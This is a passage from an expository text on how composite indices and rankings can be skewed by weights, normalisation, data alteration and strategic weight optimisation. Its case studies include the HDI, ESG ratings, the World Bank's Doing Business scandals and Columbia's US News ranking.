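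There is much less evidence that anyone has done this to a scoring formula. If Saaty's account of the marketing literature is right, sellers do place overpriced products beside the ones they want to sell, but those decoys influence shoppers' impressions, not a formula. The losing bids that Schotanus and colleagues added to the Dutch tenders were fictional, and neither they nor the PROMETHEE theorists document a real decoy. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that decoys are rare, since a bid entered through a friendly company would look like any other poor bid.

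Someone trying to manipulate a sealed tender also has to guess the rival prices and quality scores, and needs a second bidder that the buyer will accept. They must know the formula too, because a decoy that works under one can backfire under another. Some Dutch buyers deduct points in proportion to how far a price exceeds the lowest one. Under that rule, R would push Q further behind P and win the contract itself. But a public ranking shows the scores of A, B and C, so anyone who knows that the publisher uses min-max scaling can work out, before entering anything, that D needs just over 7⅓ on the second criterion.

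## Indices of countries, universities and companies, 1990 to 2022

Since 1990, the United Nations Development Programme has published the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines each country's health, education and income into one number. Governments and investors act on this and similar scores for universities, companies and national business regulations, so it matters what drives a score and who can change it. The World Bank had used its Doing Business index to justify, design or monitor 681 lending projects worth $15.5 billion, according to an outside review of the index, also titled *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021).

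### Why a weight is not an influence

Most publishers state their weights openly, and readers take a weight of 50 per cent to mean half of the result. Here are four imaginary universities, with equal weights on research and teaching:

| University | Research | Teaching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 55 | 37.5 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 42.5 |
| C | 60 | 45 | 52.5 |
| D | 80 | 55 | 67.5 |

The universities rank in the same order by total as by research mark. Teaching has half the weight, but the teaching marks differ by at most ten points, while the research marks differ by up to sixty.

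Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, propose a measure of what a criterion contributes in practice. They ask by what fraction the variance of the total scores $y$ would fall, on average, if criterion $x_i$ could be held fixed:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[\,y\mid x_i\,]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

When the total rises in a straight line with a criterion, the criterion's influence equals the squared correlation between the two. In the example, the marks for research and teaching are uncorrelated, with variances of 500 and 25. Research therefore has an influence of 500/525, or 95 per cent, and teaching has 5 per cent.

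Min-max scaling doesn't solve the problem, because two criteria with the same range can still have different variances. If we rescale both columns to run from 0 to 100, research becomes 0, 33, 67 and 100, and teaching becomes 100, 0, 0 and 100. The weights are still equal, but teaching now has 64 per cent of the influence and A rises from last place to second. Dividing each column by its standard deviation would equalise the variances, but Paruolo and colleagues point out that this method works badly when a few alternatives have extreme values and makes scores harder to compare from year to year.

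Correlation between criteria causes a further problem that no rescaling can remove. Take two criteria with equal variances, weights of 80 and 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.8. Their influences are 0.98 and 0.75, which add up to more than one because the criteria overlap. The publisher can't do much about this by changing the weights. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the criteria, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{corr}(y,x_2)}{\mathrm{corr}(y,x_1)}=\frac{w_2+\rho\,w_1}{w_1+\rho\,w_2}$$

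Setting $w_2$ to zero lowers this ratio only to $\rho$. The second criterion still has 0.8², or 64 per cent, of the influence of the first, although it no longer enters the formula. A publisher who wanted it to have a quarter of the first's influence would need a negative weight.

In real indices, the weight of a component can also differ from its influence on the total. In the 2009 HDI, life expectancy and income each had a weight of a third, adult literacy two ninths and school enrolment one ninth. All four had influences between 0.78 and 0.84, because countries that do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". In the 2008 university ranking of the Times Higher Education Supplement, the ratio of teachers to students, which was meant to capture teaching, had a weight of 20 per cent but only 9 per cent of the combined influence.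 The Sustainable Society Index gave equal weights to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world", but holding the first fixed would have cut the variance of the total by 67 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the second. In four of the five weighted sums they tested, no set of positive weights could have given the components the importance the publisher had announced.

This measure of influence describes what separates the alternatives across the whole list. A single university's gain from raising one of its own marks still depends on that mark's weight, so University A gains half a point in its total score for every extra point of teaching, however little teaching contributes to the overall spread. Influence is therefore useful for finding out what a ranking rewards in general, while the weight is more useful to someone who suspects a particular university of inflating a figure.

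### Varying the recipe

The standard guide for publishers, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, advises them to test their own rankings in two stages. In the first, uncertainty analysis, the publisher lists every choice that could reasonably have been made differently, such as which indicators to include, how to fill in missing data, how to normalise, which weights to use and how to aggregate. A computer then recalculates the ranking many times, each time with a random combination of options, which gives each alternative a spread of ranks instead of one. In the second stage, sensitivity analysis, the publisher works out how much of that spread comes from each choice, using the ratio of variances described above with choices in place of criteria.

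Suppose the publisher ranking the four universities can't decide between the raw marks and min-max scaling, and considers any weight on teaching from 30 to 70 per cent defensible. We toss a coin for the scaling and draw the weight uniformly from that range. D always comes first, since no other university beats it on either criterion. A ranks anywhere from second to fourth, depending mostly on the scaling, which accounts for 84 per cent of the variance in its rank. The weight accounts for 9 per cent, and the interaction between the two for the remaining 7 per cent.

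The test's result depends on which alternatives the analyst allows. If the publisher rules out min-max scaling before starting, A comes last in 11 of 12 runs and its rank looks fairly secure. The test also takes the data as given, apart from any gaps, so it can't detect a false entry.

### One number or many

According to the OECD handbook, a composite sums up a complicated subject, is easier to read than a long list of separate indicators, and draws public attention to a country's performance. The handbook also warns that a badly built one can mislead policymakers or hide a serious failure in one area, and that an interested party can misuse it to support a policy already chosen. It recommends openness and testing to address these dangers.

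In *Mashup indices of development*, the economist Martin Ravallion is more sceptical. He calls a composite index a "mashup" if neither theory nor established practice does much to guide its design. Its producer is "essentially free to set" an unusually large number of moving parts. Ravallion accepts that a single number is appealing, but doubts that it adds much to a "dashboard" that shows the components separately. A consumer price index can use market prices to add up unlike things, but no market sets a price for a year of schooling in terms of clean water.

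Paruolo and colleagues quote a commission led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, which found in 2009 that producers of composite indices often state their weights very clearly but seldom spell out or justify what those weights imply about values.

The HDI shows how hard these implications can be to see. Until 2009 it was a weighted sum. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme switched to a geometric mean of the three components, which is a weighted product with equal weights:

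$$y=(x_{\text{life}}\cdot x_{\text{education}}\cdot x_{\text{income}})^{1/3}$$

The purpose was to let a high score on one component only partly offset a low score on another. A country with component scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 gets 0.70 with the ordinary average and 0.62 with the geometric one, while a country with 0.7 on every component gets 0.70 with both. Paruolo and colleagues found that the three equally weighted components also had nearly equal influence on the 2010 index, although they calculate that this would have been true with an ordinary average too.

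The new formula also changed how much income makes up for a year of life. Let $Y$ be yearly income per person in dollars and $L$ life expectancy. The index uses the logarithm of income, and the old version ran from 25 to 85 years and from $100 to $40,000. The income that offset the loss of one year of life expectancy was therefore

$$\frac{Y\,\ln(40{,}000/100)}{85-25}\approx 0.1\,Y$$

or about a tenth of a year's income in any country below the upper limit. Under the geometric mean, what counts is the percentage change in each component. The 2010 index measured life expectancy from 20 years and income from $163, so the exchange became

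$$\frac{Y\,\ln(Y/163)}{L-20}$$

In the 2010 data, Zimbabwe had an income of $176 per person and a life expectancy of 47. Under the old Human Development Index formula, an extra year of life expectancy there raised the score as much as about $18 of extra income per person. Under the new formula, the equivalent was 50 cents. For a country with an income of $30,000 per person and a life expectancy of 80, the figures are about $3,000 and $2,600. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the bottom of the scale that a few extra dollars raised the income component by a large percentage, so very little income was needed to match an extra year of life. If the bottom of the scale had stayed at $100, the new formula would have given $3.70. Ravallion made this complaint at length in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*.

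The United Nations did not set out to value a year of life in Zimbabwe at 50 cents, but a government that wanted to climb the ranking at the lowest cost would respond to exactly these rates. A defender of the index can fairly reply that it measures achievement and that no finance ministry should use it to guide spending. Publishing the indicators separately avoids the problem but leaves readers to make the trade-off themselves, and they may do so carelessly or not at all.

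### Why ratings of the same company disagree

Investors who care about more than profit buy ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance records. Rating agencies disagree widely on these scores. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six leading agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014 and found pairwise correlations from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99.

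Berg and colleagues wanted to know how much of the disagreement came from differences in scope, measurement and weights. Scope divergence arises when one agency counts something that another leaves out, such as lobbying. Measurement divergence arises when two agencies assess the same thing with different indicators. For example, one might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases employees bring.

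For "Aggregate Confusion: The Divergence of ESG Ratings" (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted all 709 indicators used by six rating agencies into 64 categories. For each agency, they averaged the indicators within each category, then used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced its published ratings. The estimates were 79 to 99 per cent accurate, which allowed them to compare the agencies within one framework. Differences in how the agencies measured the same category accounted for 56 per cent of the divergence in ratings, differences in which categories they covered for 38 per cent, and differences in weights for 6 per cent.

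The split between scope and measurement depends partly on how one groups the indicators into categories. If only identical indicators counted as measuring the same thing, the agencies would have nothing in common and all the divergence would be classed as scope. Berg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with categories from an outside standards board, and again with 2017 data, and got similar results.

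They also found signs of a halo effect. A company that scores well with an agency in one category tends to score well with the same agency in the others, even after allowing for the company and the category. The effect explains 15 per cent of the variation in category scores. It may help explain why weights matter so little here, since changing the weights on scores that rise and fall together barely alters the total.

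The data and the list of what each rating counts are therefore the first places to look when two ratings differ. Berg and colleagues conclude that aligning the agencies' weights would achieve little. Making every agency measure the same things in the same way would go further, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose it because they think it would fix in place an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate.

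The 6 per cent figure applies to agencies that chose their weights for general use. It is not an upper limit on what someone could do by searching for the weights that put a chosen company first. Researchers have since treated that search as an optimisation problem.

### Chile in *Doing Business*

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports, published as a separate series from 2004, scored up to 191 economies on how easily a small or medium-sized domestic firm could register, get electricity, pay taxes and so on. For the 2020 edition, according to Alfaro and colleagues, staff scaled each of 41 components from 0 to 100, averaged them into ten topics, and averaged the topics into a total, using equal weights at both steps. The end points of the scales usually stayed the same for several years, so adding an economy could not shift them as described in the previous section.

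Equal weights can still be manipulated, because anyone who adds a component reduces the weights of the others. Until the 2015 edition, the topic "getting electricity" consisted of the number of procedures, the time and the cost. The 2016 edition added an index of supply reliability, which reduced each of the older components from a third of the topic to a quarter, and from 3.3 to 2.5 per cent of the total.

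Chile's rank fell from 34th in the 2014 edition to 41st, 48th and then 57th, then rose slightly to 55th in the 2018 edition, according to Scroll.in's *Amid charges of political bias*. The socialist Michelle Bachelet was president for most of that time. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, told the *Wall Street Journal* that changes in method had given a wrong impression of Chile, and apologised to the country. The newspaper reported that he suspected political motives, but a few days later he wrote that he had not meant to suggest this and had seen no sign of manipulation.

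The Bank asked outside auditors to investigate. Morck and Shou (2018), in *On the Integrity of the “Ease of Doing Business” Indicators*, traced the scores of Chile and twelve other economies in the 2015 to 2017 editions back to the original questionnaires. They found no tampering, and received a reasonable justification from the staff for every change of method. They also measured what the changes did. In each year when the Bank revised a topic, it had recalculated the previous year's scores under the new method, so the auditors could subtract one version from the other:

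| Edition | Change in Chile's total due to method | Average change, all economies |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| 2016 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| 2017 | −0.7 | −0.3 |

Of the eleven revisions to single topics, eight lowered Chile's score, two raised it and one made no difference. A new checklist for "getting credit" caused the biggest drop, from 68.8 to 50, and a new index for "resolving insolvency" caused the biggest rise, from 31.5 to 47.

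These figures make a plot against Chile look unlikely, since a plot would probably not have included a gain of 15.5 points. They are less useful for explaining Chile's rank, which depends on countries with similar scores, because the average over all economies may not reflect those countries. Sandefur and Wadhwa, in *Chart of the Week #3*, recalculated the ranks for every edition from 2006 to 2018 with one fixed method and one fixed list of countries. They concluded that changes of method had caused massive movements in Chile's rank, though for most other countries the gap between the published and recalculated ranks was much smaller. Romer published a similar comparison. According to Mother Jones' *Paul Romer Explains the “Doing Business” Ranking FUBAR* (2018), it showed that under the old method Chile would have dropped under the conservative president before Bachelet and then stayed roughly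 level under her.

Defenders of the index replied that the changes were not arbitrary. The Center for Global Development's *Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (2018) points out that an external assessment in 2013 had recommended a broader set of indicators. Sandefur and Wadhwa also thought a conspiracy unlikely, but objected that the staff could see how a new method would affect the ranking before adopting it. They argue that the staff would surely have re-examined a revision that put Chile first in the world. This objection holds even if everyone was honest, because people who check only surprising results will end up with a method that suits their expectations.

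In Chile's case, the Bank changed the method, and the auditors found the data intact. The weights of individual components changed even though the formal rule of equal weights stayed in place.

### China's seven places

In October 2017, managers altered China's figures in the 2018 edition after the final report had gone through its reviews. In June 2018, writing about the editions up to 2017, Morck and Shou thought it "exceedingly improbable" that anyone could manipulate one country's figures, because several departments reviewed them.

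The evidence comes from *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), which the law firm WilmerHale prepared for the Bank's board. It draws on some 80,000 documents and more than three dozen interviews. In the autumn of 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and China was an important participant. Chinese officials had complained for months that their rank of 78th did not reflect their reforms. The draft of the new edition ranked China 85th. China's score had improved, but the scores of countries near it in the ranking had improved more.

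A manager approved the report for printing on 16 October. Over the next few days, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and then its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, discussed with the index's managers how China's rank might rise. The investigators' account allows us to compare the options:

| Option | What it would alter | Effect on China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include Hong Kong's data | Method | 70th | Georgieva rejected it for political reasons |
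| Include Macao's data as well | Method | Unknown | The Bank collected no data for Macao |
| Count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | Method | Higher score | Managers dropped it because other countries would rise too |
| Change three entries | Data | 78th | The Bank published it |

The three entries concerned starting a business, legal rights in getting credit, and paying taxes. Managers looked for figures that were open to some "reasonable question" and could be changed with the "least damage" elsewhere. For legal rights, they gave China more points for a law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, which made the change defensible, and no other country had such a law, so no other score would change. Together, the three changes added nearly one point to China's score and moved the country up seven places, back to its previous year's rank.

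Changing the method is a clumsy way to favour one country, because the change applies to every country and leaves a public trace. Altering a few disputed entries is more precise. Where many countries have similar scores, small alterations can change a country's rank, and reviews in 2008 and 2013 had cited this as one reason to distrust the ranking.

The investigators found similar interference in the 2020 edition. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index who by then directed the department responsible for it, wanted Jordan removed from first place among the most improved countries. When a check confirmed Jordan's data, staff altered Saudi Arabia's instead, raising its score above Jordan's. Djankov also had the team disregard three reforms in Azerbaijan, and he brought forward a planned change to the topic on minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The change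 also lowered many other countries' scores.

Some of those named dispute this account. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings" about her role, according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 report, but the investigators did not believe him because emails and building records contradicted him. The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered changes to the data, and did not suggest that Chinese officials had behaved improperly. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, Romer says these events support his concern about how easily the rankings could be manipulated.

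The reviews failed because staff could still change the figures during and after them. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review* describes three layers of checks in the database, followed by meetings with managers and a round of comments from the rest of the Bank. During that last round, the team could update the data again, subject to the same three layers. These steps offer little protection when senior managers want the change. Staff told WilmerHale that they feared for their jobs if they objected, and the team had few written rules to cite. The Bank also sold advice to governments on improving their business regulations, which gave it an interest in seeing its clients rise in the rankings.

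### The end of the ranking

The World Bank paused its *Doing Business* report in August 2020, after staff had reported data irregularities in June. The Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) promised an internal audit and corrections for the countries most affected. A year later, Alfaro and colleagues advised the Bank to keep collecting the indicators but to stop adding them up and ranking countries. They objected that the weights were arbitrary and that, for some components, nobody could say whether a higher or lower value was better. A tax rate of zero, for example, is good for a firm's accounts but leaves the government unable to build the roads that the firm uses.

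The Bank had rejected the same advice in 2013. It argued that the report would lose influence without a ranking, and that others would calculate one anyway. An Indian newspaper's account, quoted by Morck and Shou, supports the first point. It describes how a low rank led the prime minister to order faster reforms. But a ranking with that much influence is also worth lobbying over. On the second point, Alfaro and colleagues thought that a ranking made by outsiders would at least carry less weight with the Bank and its clients.

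On 16 September 2021, the World Bank (2021) announced it was discontinuing the *Doing Business* report. The investigators had recommended written procedures, tighter control of late changes to the data, secrecy about the rankings until the report was final, routine outside audits, and publication of the underlying data so that researchers could check the results. Forum New Economy's *Rethinking the World Bank’s Doing Business Index* (2022) describes the early plan for a successor, then called "Business Enabling Environment", which was intended to give a more balanced view of public and private interests.

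The successor, *Business Ready*, appeared in October 2024 and at first covered 50 economies. It scores regulations, public services and how well the system works in practice, using expert interviews and surveys of firms. The Bank publishes a manual of procedures and the detailed data, and the open data make unexplained changes easier to spot. It gives no overall country ranking, so governments have no overall rank to lobby for. They can still care about their score on a particular topic, however, and any reader can average the scores into a ranking.

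### Columbia and *U.S. News*

The publisher altered the figures in *Doing Business*, whereas universities supply many of the figures in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American colleges. Columbia University climbed from 18th in 1988 to joint second in the ranking published in September 2021. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, published *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking*, which compared the university's submissions with its public records.

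Columbia had reported that 82.5 per cent of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students. Thaddeus estimated from the online class directory that the true share was between 62.7 and 66.9 per cent. Columbia had reported that all its full-time faculty held the highest degree in their field, but he found dozens who did not. He also disputed its figures for the share of faculty who worked full time, the student-faculty ratio and spending on instruction. Columbia had put that spending at $3.1 billion, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined, and Thaddeus argued that much of it was the cost of treating patients at the medical centre.

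At the end of June 2022 Columbia said it would submit no data for the next ranking while it reviewed its figures, and in July *U.S. News* removed it from the current one. In September the university conceded two of Thaddeus's points, saying it had used outdated or incorrect methods for class size and faculty degrees. It released new figures of 57 per cent for small classes, which was below Thaddeus's lowest estimate, and 95 per cent for faculty degrees. It did not concede his argument about spending.

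A few days later *U.S. News* placed Columbia 18th, a fall of 16 places. Class size and faculty degrees made up 8 and 3 per cent of the formula. *U.S. News* had received no submission, so it used federal data for some inputs and assigned its own values to others. Part of the fall may come from those substitutes, so it doesn't measure how much the wrong figures had helped.

Columbia's ranking was based on wrong data, but *U.S. News* applied the same weights and method to every other university. Columbia admitted that its methods were faulty, which leaves open whether anyone there intended to mislead. *U.S. News* had published the 8 per cent weight on class size, so anyone could criticise it, but the error in the data came to light only when a member of Columbia's faculty counted the classes.

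## Choosing weights to get a wanted ranking, 2017 onwards

In a 2018 article in the journal *Omega*, Dong and colleagues expressed strategic weighting, the search for weights that produce a wanted result, as two optimisation problems. One is to find how far a choice of weights can move an alternative up or down the ranking. The other is to find the smallest change in the weights that produces a wanted ranking.

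### Three alternatives, three winners

Their opening example has three alternatives with normalised scores on four criteria:

| Alternative | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.59 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| $x_2$ | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.46 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

Three sets of weights give these weighted sums:

| Weights | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Order |
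|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.709 | 0.624 | **0.840** | $x_3, x_1, x_2$ |
| 0.1, 0.45, 0.24, 0.21 | **0.833** | 0.757 | 0.631 | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.740 | **0.806** | 0.650 | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ |

(The article gives the order for the first set as $x_3, x_2, x_1$, which doesn't match its own scores.) Each alternative ranks first under one set of weights. Every criterion has between 10 and 50 per cent of the weight in each set, so a critic who saw only one set would find little to object to.

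### Computing the ranking range

An alternative's rank is one plus the number of alternatives that score higher. Trying weights at random gives a rough idea of its ranking range, from best possible rank to worst, but can miss a rank that only a few unusual weights produce. Dong and colleagues find the exact ends with a mixed 0-1 linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some unknowns can take any value and others must be 0 or 1. For alternative $x_k$, with $S$ as the weighted sum, the programme is

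$$\text{minimise}\quad 1+\sum_{i\neq k} y_i$$

subject to

$$S(x_i) > S(x_k)-(1-y_i)M \qquad S(x_i)\le S(x_k)+y_iM$$

$$\sum_j w_j=1 \qquad w_j\ge 0 \qquad y_i\in\{0,1\}$$

The computer chooses the weights $w_j$ and a switch $y_i$ for each rival. $M$ is a number so large that any condition containing it holds automatically. If $y_i=1$, $M$ disappears from the left-hand condition, which then requires the rival to score higher than $x_k$. If $y_i=0$, $M$ disappears from the right-hand condition, which then requires the rival to score no higher than $x_k$. The sum of the switches is therefore the number of rivals ahead of $x_k$. Minimising this sum gives the best rank, and maximising it gives the worst.

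We can often estimate the range without a computer. If one criterion has all the weight, the total equals the score on that criterion, so the range must include the alternative's rank on each criterion. In the example, each alternative comes first on at least one criterion and last on another, so all three have a range of 1 to 3. Dominance rules out some ranks. An alternative with four rivals that beat it on every criterion can never rank above fifth, and one that is at least as good as ten others on every criterion always ranks at least ten places above last.

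Dong and colleagues applied the programme to 50 universities and six indicators from the Academic Ranking of World Universities. The average distance between a university's best and worst possible ranks was 28 places. The top university led on five of the six indicators, and no weights could push it below second. Another university was third for the number of indexed papers and last for staff with Nobel Prizes or Fields Medals, and its possible rank ran from 3rd to 50th. A third university ranked no higher than third on any single indicator but could reach second when indicators were combined.

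### The smallest change that works

A manipulator who replaces equal weights with 100 per cent on one criterion will attract attention. The other programme therefore starts from weights $w^0$ that people would accept and looks for the nearest ones that give the wanted rank $r^*$:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_j |w_j-w_j^0| \qquad\text{subject to}\quad r_w(x_k)=r^*(x_k)$$

The condition on the rank uses the same switches, and the manipulator can impose it on several alternatives at once. Dong and colleagues keep the problem linear by replacing each absolute value with a new unknown $g_j$, which must be at least $w_j-w_j^0$ and at least $w_j^0-w_j$, and minimising the sum of the $g_j$.

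With equal weights, the alternatives $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the small example score 0.755, 0.715 and 0.725, so $x_1$ ranks first. The smallest weight change that puts $x_3$ first moves about 3.3 percentage points from criterion 2, where $x_3$ trails $x_1$ by the most, to criterion 1, where it leads by the most. Putting $x_2$ first requires moving slightly more than 10 points from criterion 2 to criterion 3.

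Dong and colleagues looked for weights that would raise one of the universities from seventh place, its rank under equal weights, to second. Their solution gives 16.7 per cent to alumni prizes, 45.7 to staff prizes, 37.6 to performance per head and nothing to the other three indicators. On the scores as published, these weights put the university second by 78.02 to 78.00, but on the min-max scale that the article describes, they leave it third. Weights of 5, 45, 10, 5, 5 and 30 per cent, in the article's order of indicators, are closer to equal weights, since they move 42 points of weight instead of 50. They put the university second on both scales and keep all six indicators. Three of the other sets of weights printed in the article add up to more than one. The method is sound, but its published results need checking before anyone relies on them.

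Changing the weights can move a single alternative to any rank between its best and worst possible ranks, unless two rivals always overtake it together, as rivals with identical scores on every criterion would. Moving several alternatives to chosen ranks at once is much harder. With suitable weights, the universities in 9th, 10th, 11th and 13th place could individually reach 3rd, 4th, 5th and 6th respectively, but no single set of weights would put all four in those places.

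### Weights on positions instead of criteria

Dong and colleagues compared the weighted sum, which they call the weighted average, with ordered weighted averaging, a rule that Ronald Yager proposed in 1988. It sorts each alternative's scores from highest to lowest before applying the weights:

$$\text{OWA}(x)=\sum_j w_j\,v_{(j)}(x)$$

where $v_{(j)}(x)$ is the $j$-th highest score of $x$. The first weight applies to each alternative's best score, whichever criterion that is, the second to its next best, and so on. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum rule, and equal weights give the ordinary average.

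Sorting the small example shows why this can leave less room for manipulation:

| Alternative | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.46 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

$x_1$ is now at least as good as $x_2$ in every position, so $x_2$ can tie with it but never beat it. Sorting keeps any existing dominance and often creates more.

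With the university data, ordered weighting cut the average distance between best and worst ranks from 28 places to 20. The seventh-placed university's range shrank from 2–47 to 4–10. Dong and colleagues also generated random tables of several sizes and found that ordered weighting made the ranges much narrower on average. But it doesn't always help. The letting agent's three flats all score at least as high on space as on location, so sorting their scores changes nothing, and each flat can still win.

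The rule also can't make one criterion count more than another. A university with 90 for prizes and 40 for papers gets the same total as one with 40 for prizes and 90 for papers, whatever the weights. The weights control only how much the rule rewards outstanding strengths or penalises weaknesses, so they can't reflect a view that safety matters more than price. Sorting also requires comparing scores on different criteria directly, so the choice of scale still affects the result.

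### When the manipulator has to persuade others

A committee often sets the weights, and its members may have only rough views. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Attribute Strategic Weight Manipulation With Minimum Cost in a Group Decision*, let each expert give an interval for each weight, such as 0.1 to 0.3. The final weight is the average of the weights that the experts end up with. Moving expert $k$ outside an interval costs the manipulator a price $f_k$ per unit, in money or time, and the programme minimises the total:

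$$\sum_k f_k\sum_j d_{kj}$$

Here $d_{kj}$ is how far expert $k$'s final weight for criterion $j$ lies outside the original interval.

They tried this on the 50 universities with three experts and a price of 1 per unit of weight changed. One expert wanted papers in *Nature* and *Science* to have a weight of at least 0.4. To move four universities to chosen ranks, the manipulator had to bring that indicator's average weight down to 0.006, a total of 0.018 across the three experts. The other two experts had set no minimum for it, so the manipulator only had to talk the first down from 0.4 to 0.018, at a cost of 0.382. A separate request, to put one university third, cost nothing because the experts' intervals already allowed weights that ranked it there. Whoever turns a committee's rough answers into exact weights can therefore influence the ranking considerably without persuading anyone.

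In the simulations, manipulation cost more under ordered weighting. That comparison is hard to interpret, because the experts' intervals change meaning when the rule changes. A demand that papers in *Nature* and *Science* get at least 40 per cent of the weight becomes a demand that each university's fourth-best score get at least 40 per cent, whichever indicator that score is for. Liu and colleagues also mention that Olympic gymnastics uses a form of ordered weighting, dropping the highest and lowest marks and averaging the rest. It makes sense there because the judges are all marking the same performance.

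The manipulator may not know in advance what persuasion will cost. In *Robust Strategic Weight Manipulation Model with an Application to Environmental Assessment*, Wang and Ji (2023) look for a plan that works across a range of possible prices and test it in a numerical simulation.

### What a promise about weights is worth

Real publishers can't choose just any weights. Three years before the *Omega* article, Gertler, Mackin and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Manipulations of Ranking Systems*, had used the same kind of programme to measure how much various promises would restrict the publisher of the *U.S. News* college ranking. They had data for 102 colleges on 15 of the 17 criteria, and reproduced 96 per cent of the published order between pairs of colleges. These are some of the ranges they found:

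| College | Published rank | Any weights | Close to published weights | Published order of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 1 | 1–46 | 1–11 | 1–4 |
| Chicago | 4 | 1–65 | 1–44 | 3–16 |
| Northeastern | 42 | 2–82 | 19–72 | 32–62 |
| UC Irvine | 42 | 1–102 | 18–96 | 35–59 |

For the ten leading colleges, the gap between best and worst possible ranks averages 62 places with any weights, 27 with weights close to the published ones, and 6 with weights that keep the published order of importance. Weights count as close if none moves by more than 10 per cent (apparently percentage points) and none exceeds 20 per cent.

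A promise to keep the order of the weights prevents the publisher from favouring a minor criterion. The most extreme choices left are to put all the weight on the top criterion, split it equally between the top two, split it equally among the top three, and so on. By contrast, adding ten points to a criterion with a weight of 1 per cent would make it one of the most important in the ranking.

Finding an alternative's best rank is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large table. This offers little protection in practice, because the programme took about three seconds per college when any weights were allowed and just over one second when the weights had to keep the published order.

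Gertler and colleagues show that if a college knows the weights, it should spend its whole budget on the criterion with the highest ratio of weight to cost of improvement. If it doesn't, it has to prepare for the least favourable weights the publisher might choose, which usually means spreading the budget across several criteria. A publisher that commits to exact weights therefore gives up some of its power to manipulate the ranking, but also tells colleges which criterion to work on.

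Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking range based approach to MADM under incomplete context and its application*, use partial knowledge of the weights to rank alternatives rather than to produce a wanted ranking. In an example with five alternatives and four criteria, they assume only that criterion 3 matters at least as much as criterion 2, and criterion 2 at least as much as criterion 4. This narrows one alternative's possible ranks from 1–4 to 1–3 but leaves another's at 1–5. They then rank the alternatives by averaging each one's best possible rank, worst possible rank and mean rank over many random weights. The method doesn't require exact weights, but someone still has to decide which restrictions to impose. Because the final score depends on ranks, adding an alternative can also change the order of the others.

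Another response is to choose the option that does best under the weights least favourable to it. EPFL's *A New Paradigm for Multicriteria Decision Making* (2025) describes Professor Weber's work on choices with guaranteed worst-case performance across all plausible weights. Suppose we divide each flat's score by the highest score any flat gets under the same weights. Flat A can fall to 40 per cent and flat C to 50, but flat B never falls below 75, so B is the safest choice.

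### Other rules, and sorting into classes

The weighted sum is the easiest rule to manipulate by computer because the totals are linear in the weights. In TOPSIS, the weights enter through distances, so the conditions for getting a wanted ranking are not linear. *An evolutionary strategic weight manipulation approach for multi-attribute decision making* (Dutta, Dao and colleagues, 2021) uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a collection of trial weights and repeatedly combines and alters the most successful. This search can find weights that give the wanted ranking, but failing to find any doesn't prove that none exist. *Ranking range models under incomplete attribute weight information in the selected six* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2021) presents programmes for finding the range of ranks an option can get under TOPSIS, PROMETHEE, ELECTRE and three other methods.

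More elaborate aggregation rules can give a manipulator more options. Cui and Xia (2018) use the Choquet integral, which weights combinations of criteria as well as single criteria, so two strengths can count for more or less together than they do separately. They found wider ranking ranges than with separate weights. They also worked out what a manipulator can do when only some of the weights can be changed.

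Many publishers sort alternatives into classes, such as "recommended" and "not recommended", instead of ranking them. If the cut-offs are fixed scores, manipulation is simpler, because an alternative's class does not depend on the other alternatives. If the weights can be chosen freely, a weighted sum can take any value between an alternative's lowest and highest criterion scores. Flat B has 75 for space and 40 for location, so an agent who recommends flats scoring at least 60 can include it by giving space at least 4/7 of the weight. No weights could get it over a cut-off of 80. If the class depends on rank, as with a "top ten", the programme for the ranking range applies unchanged.

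### From possible to actual manipulation

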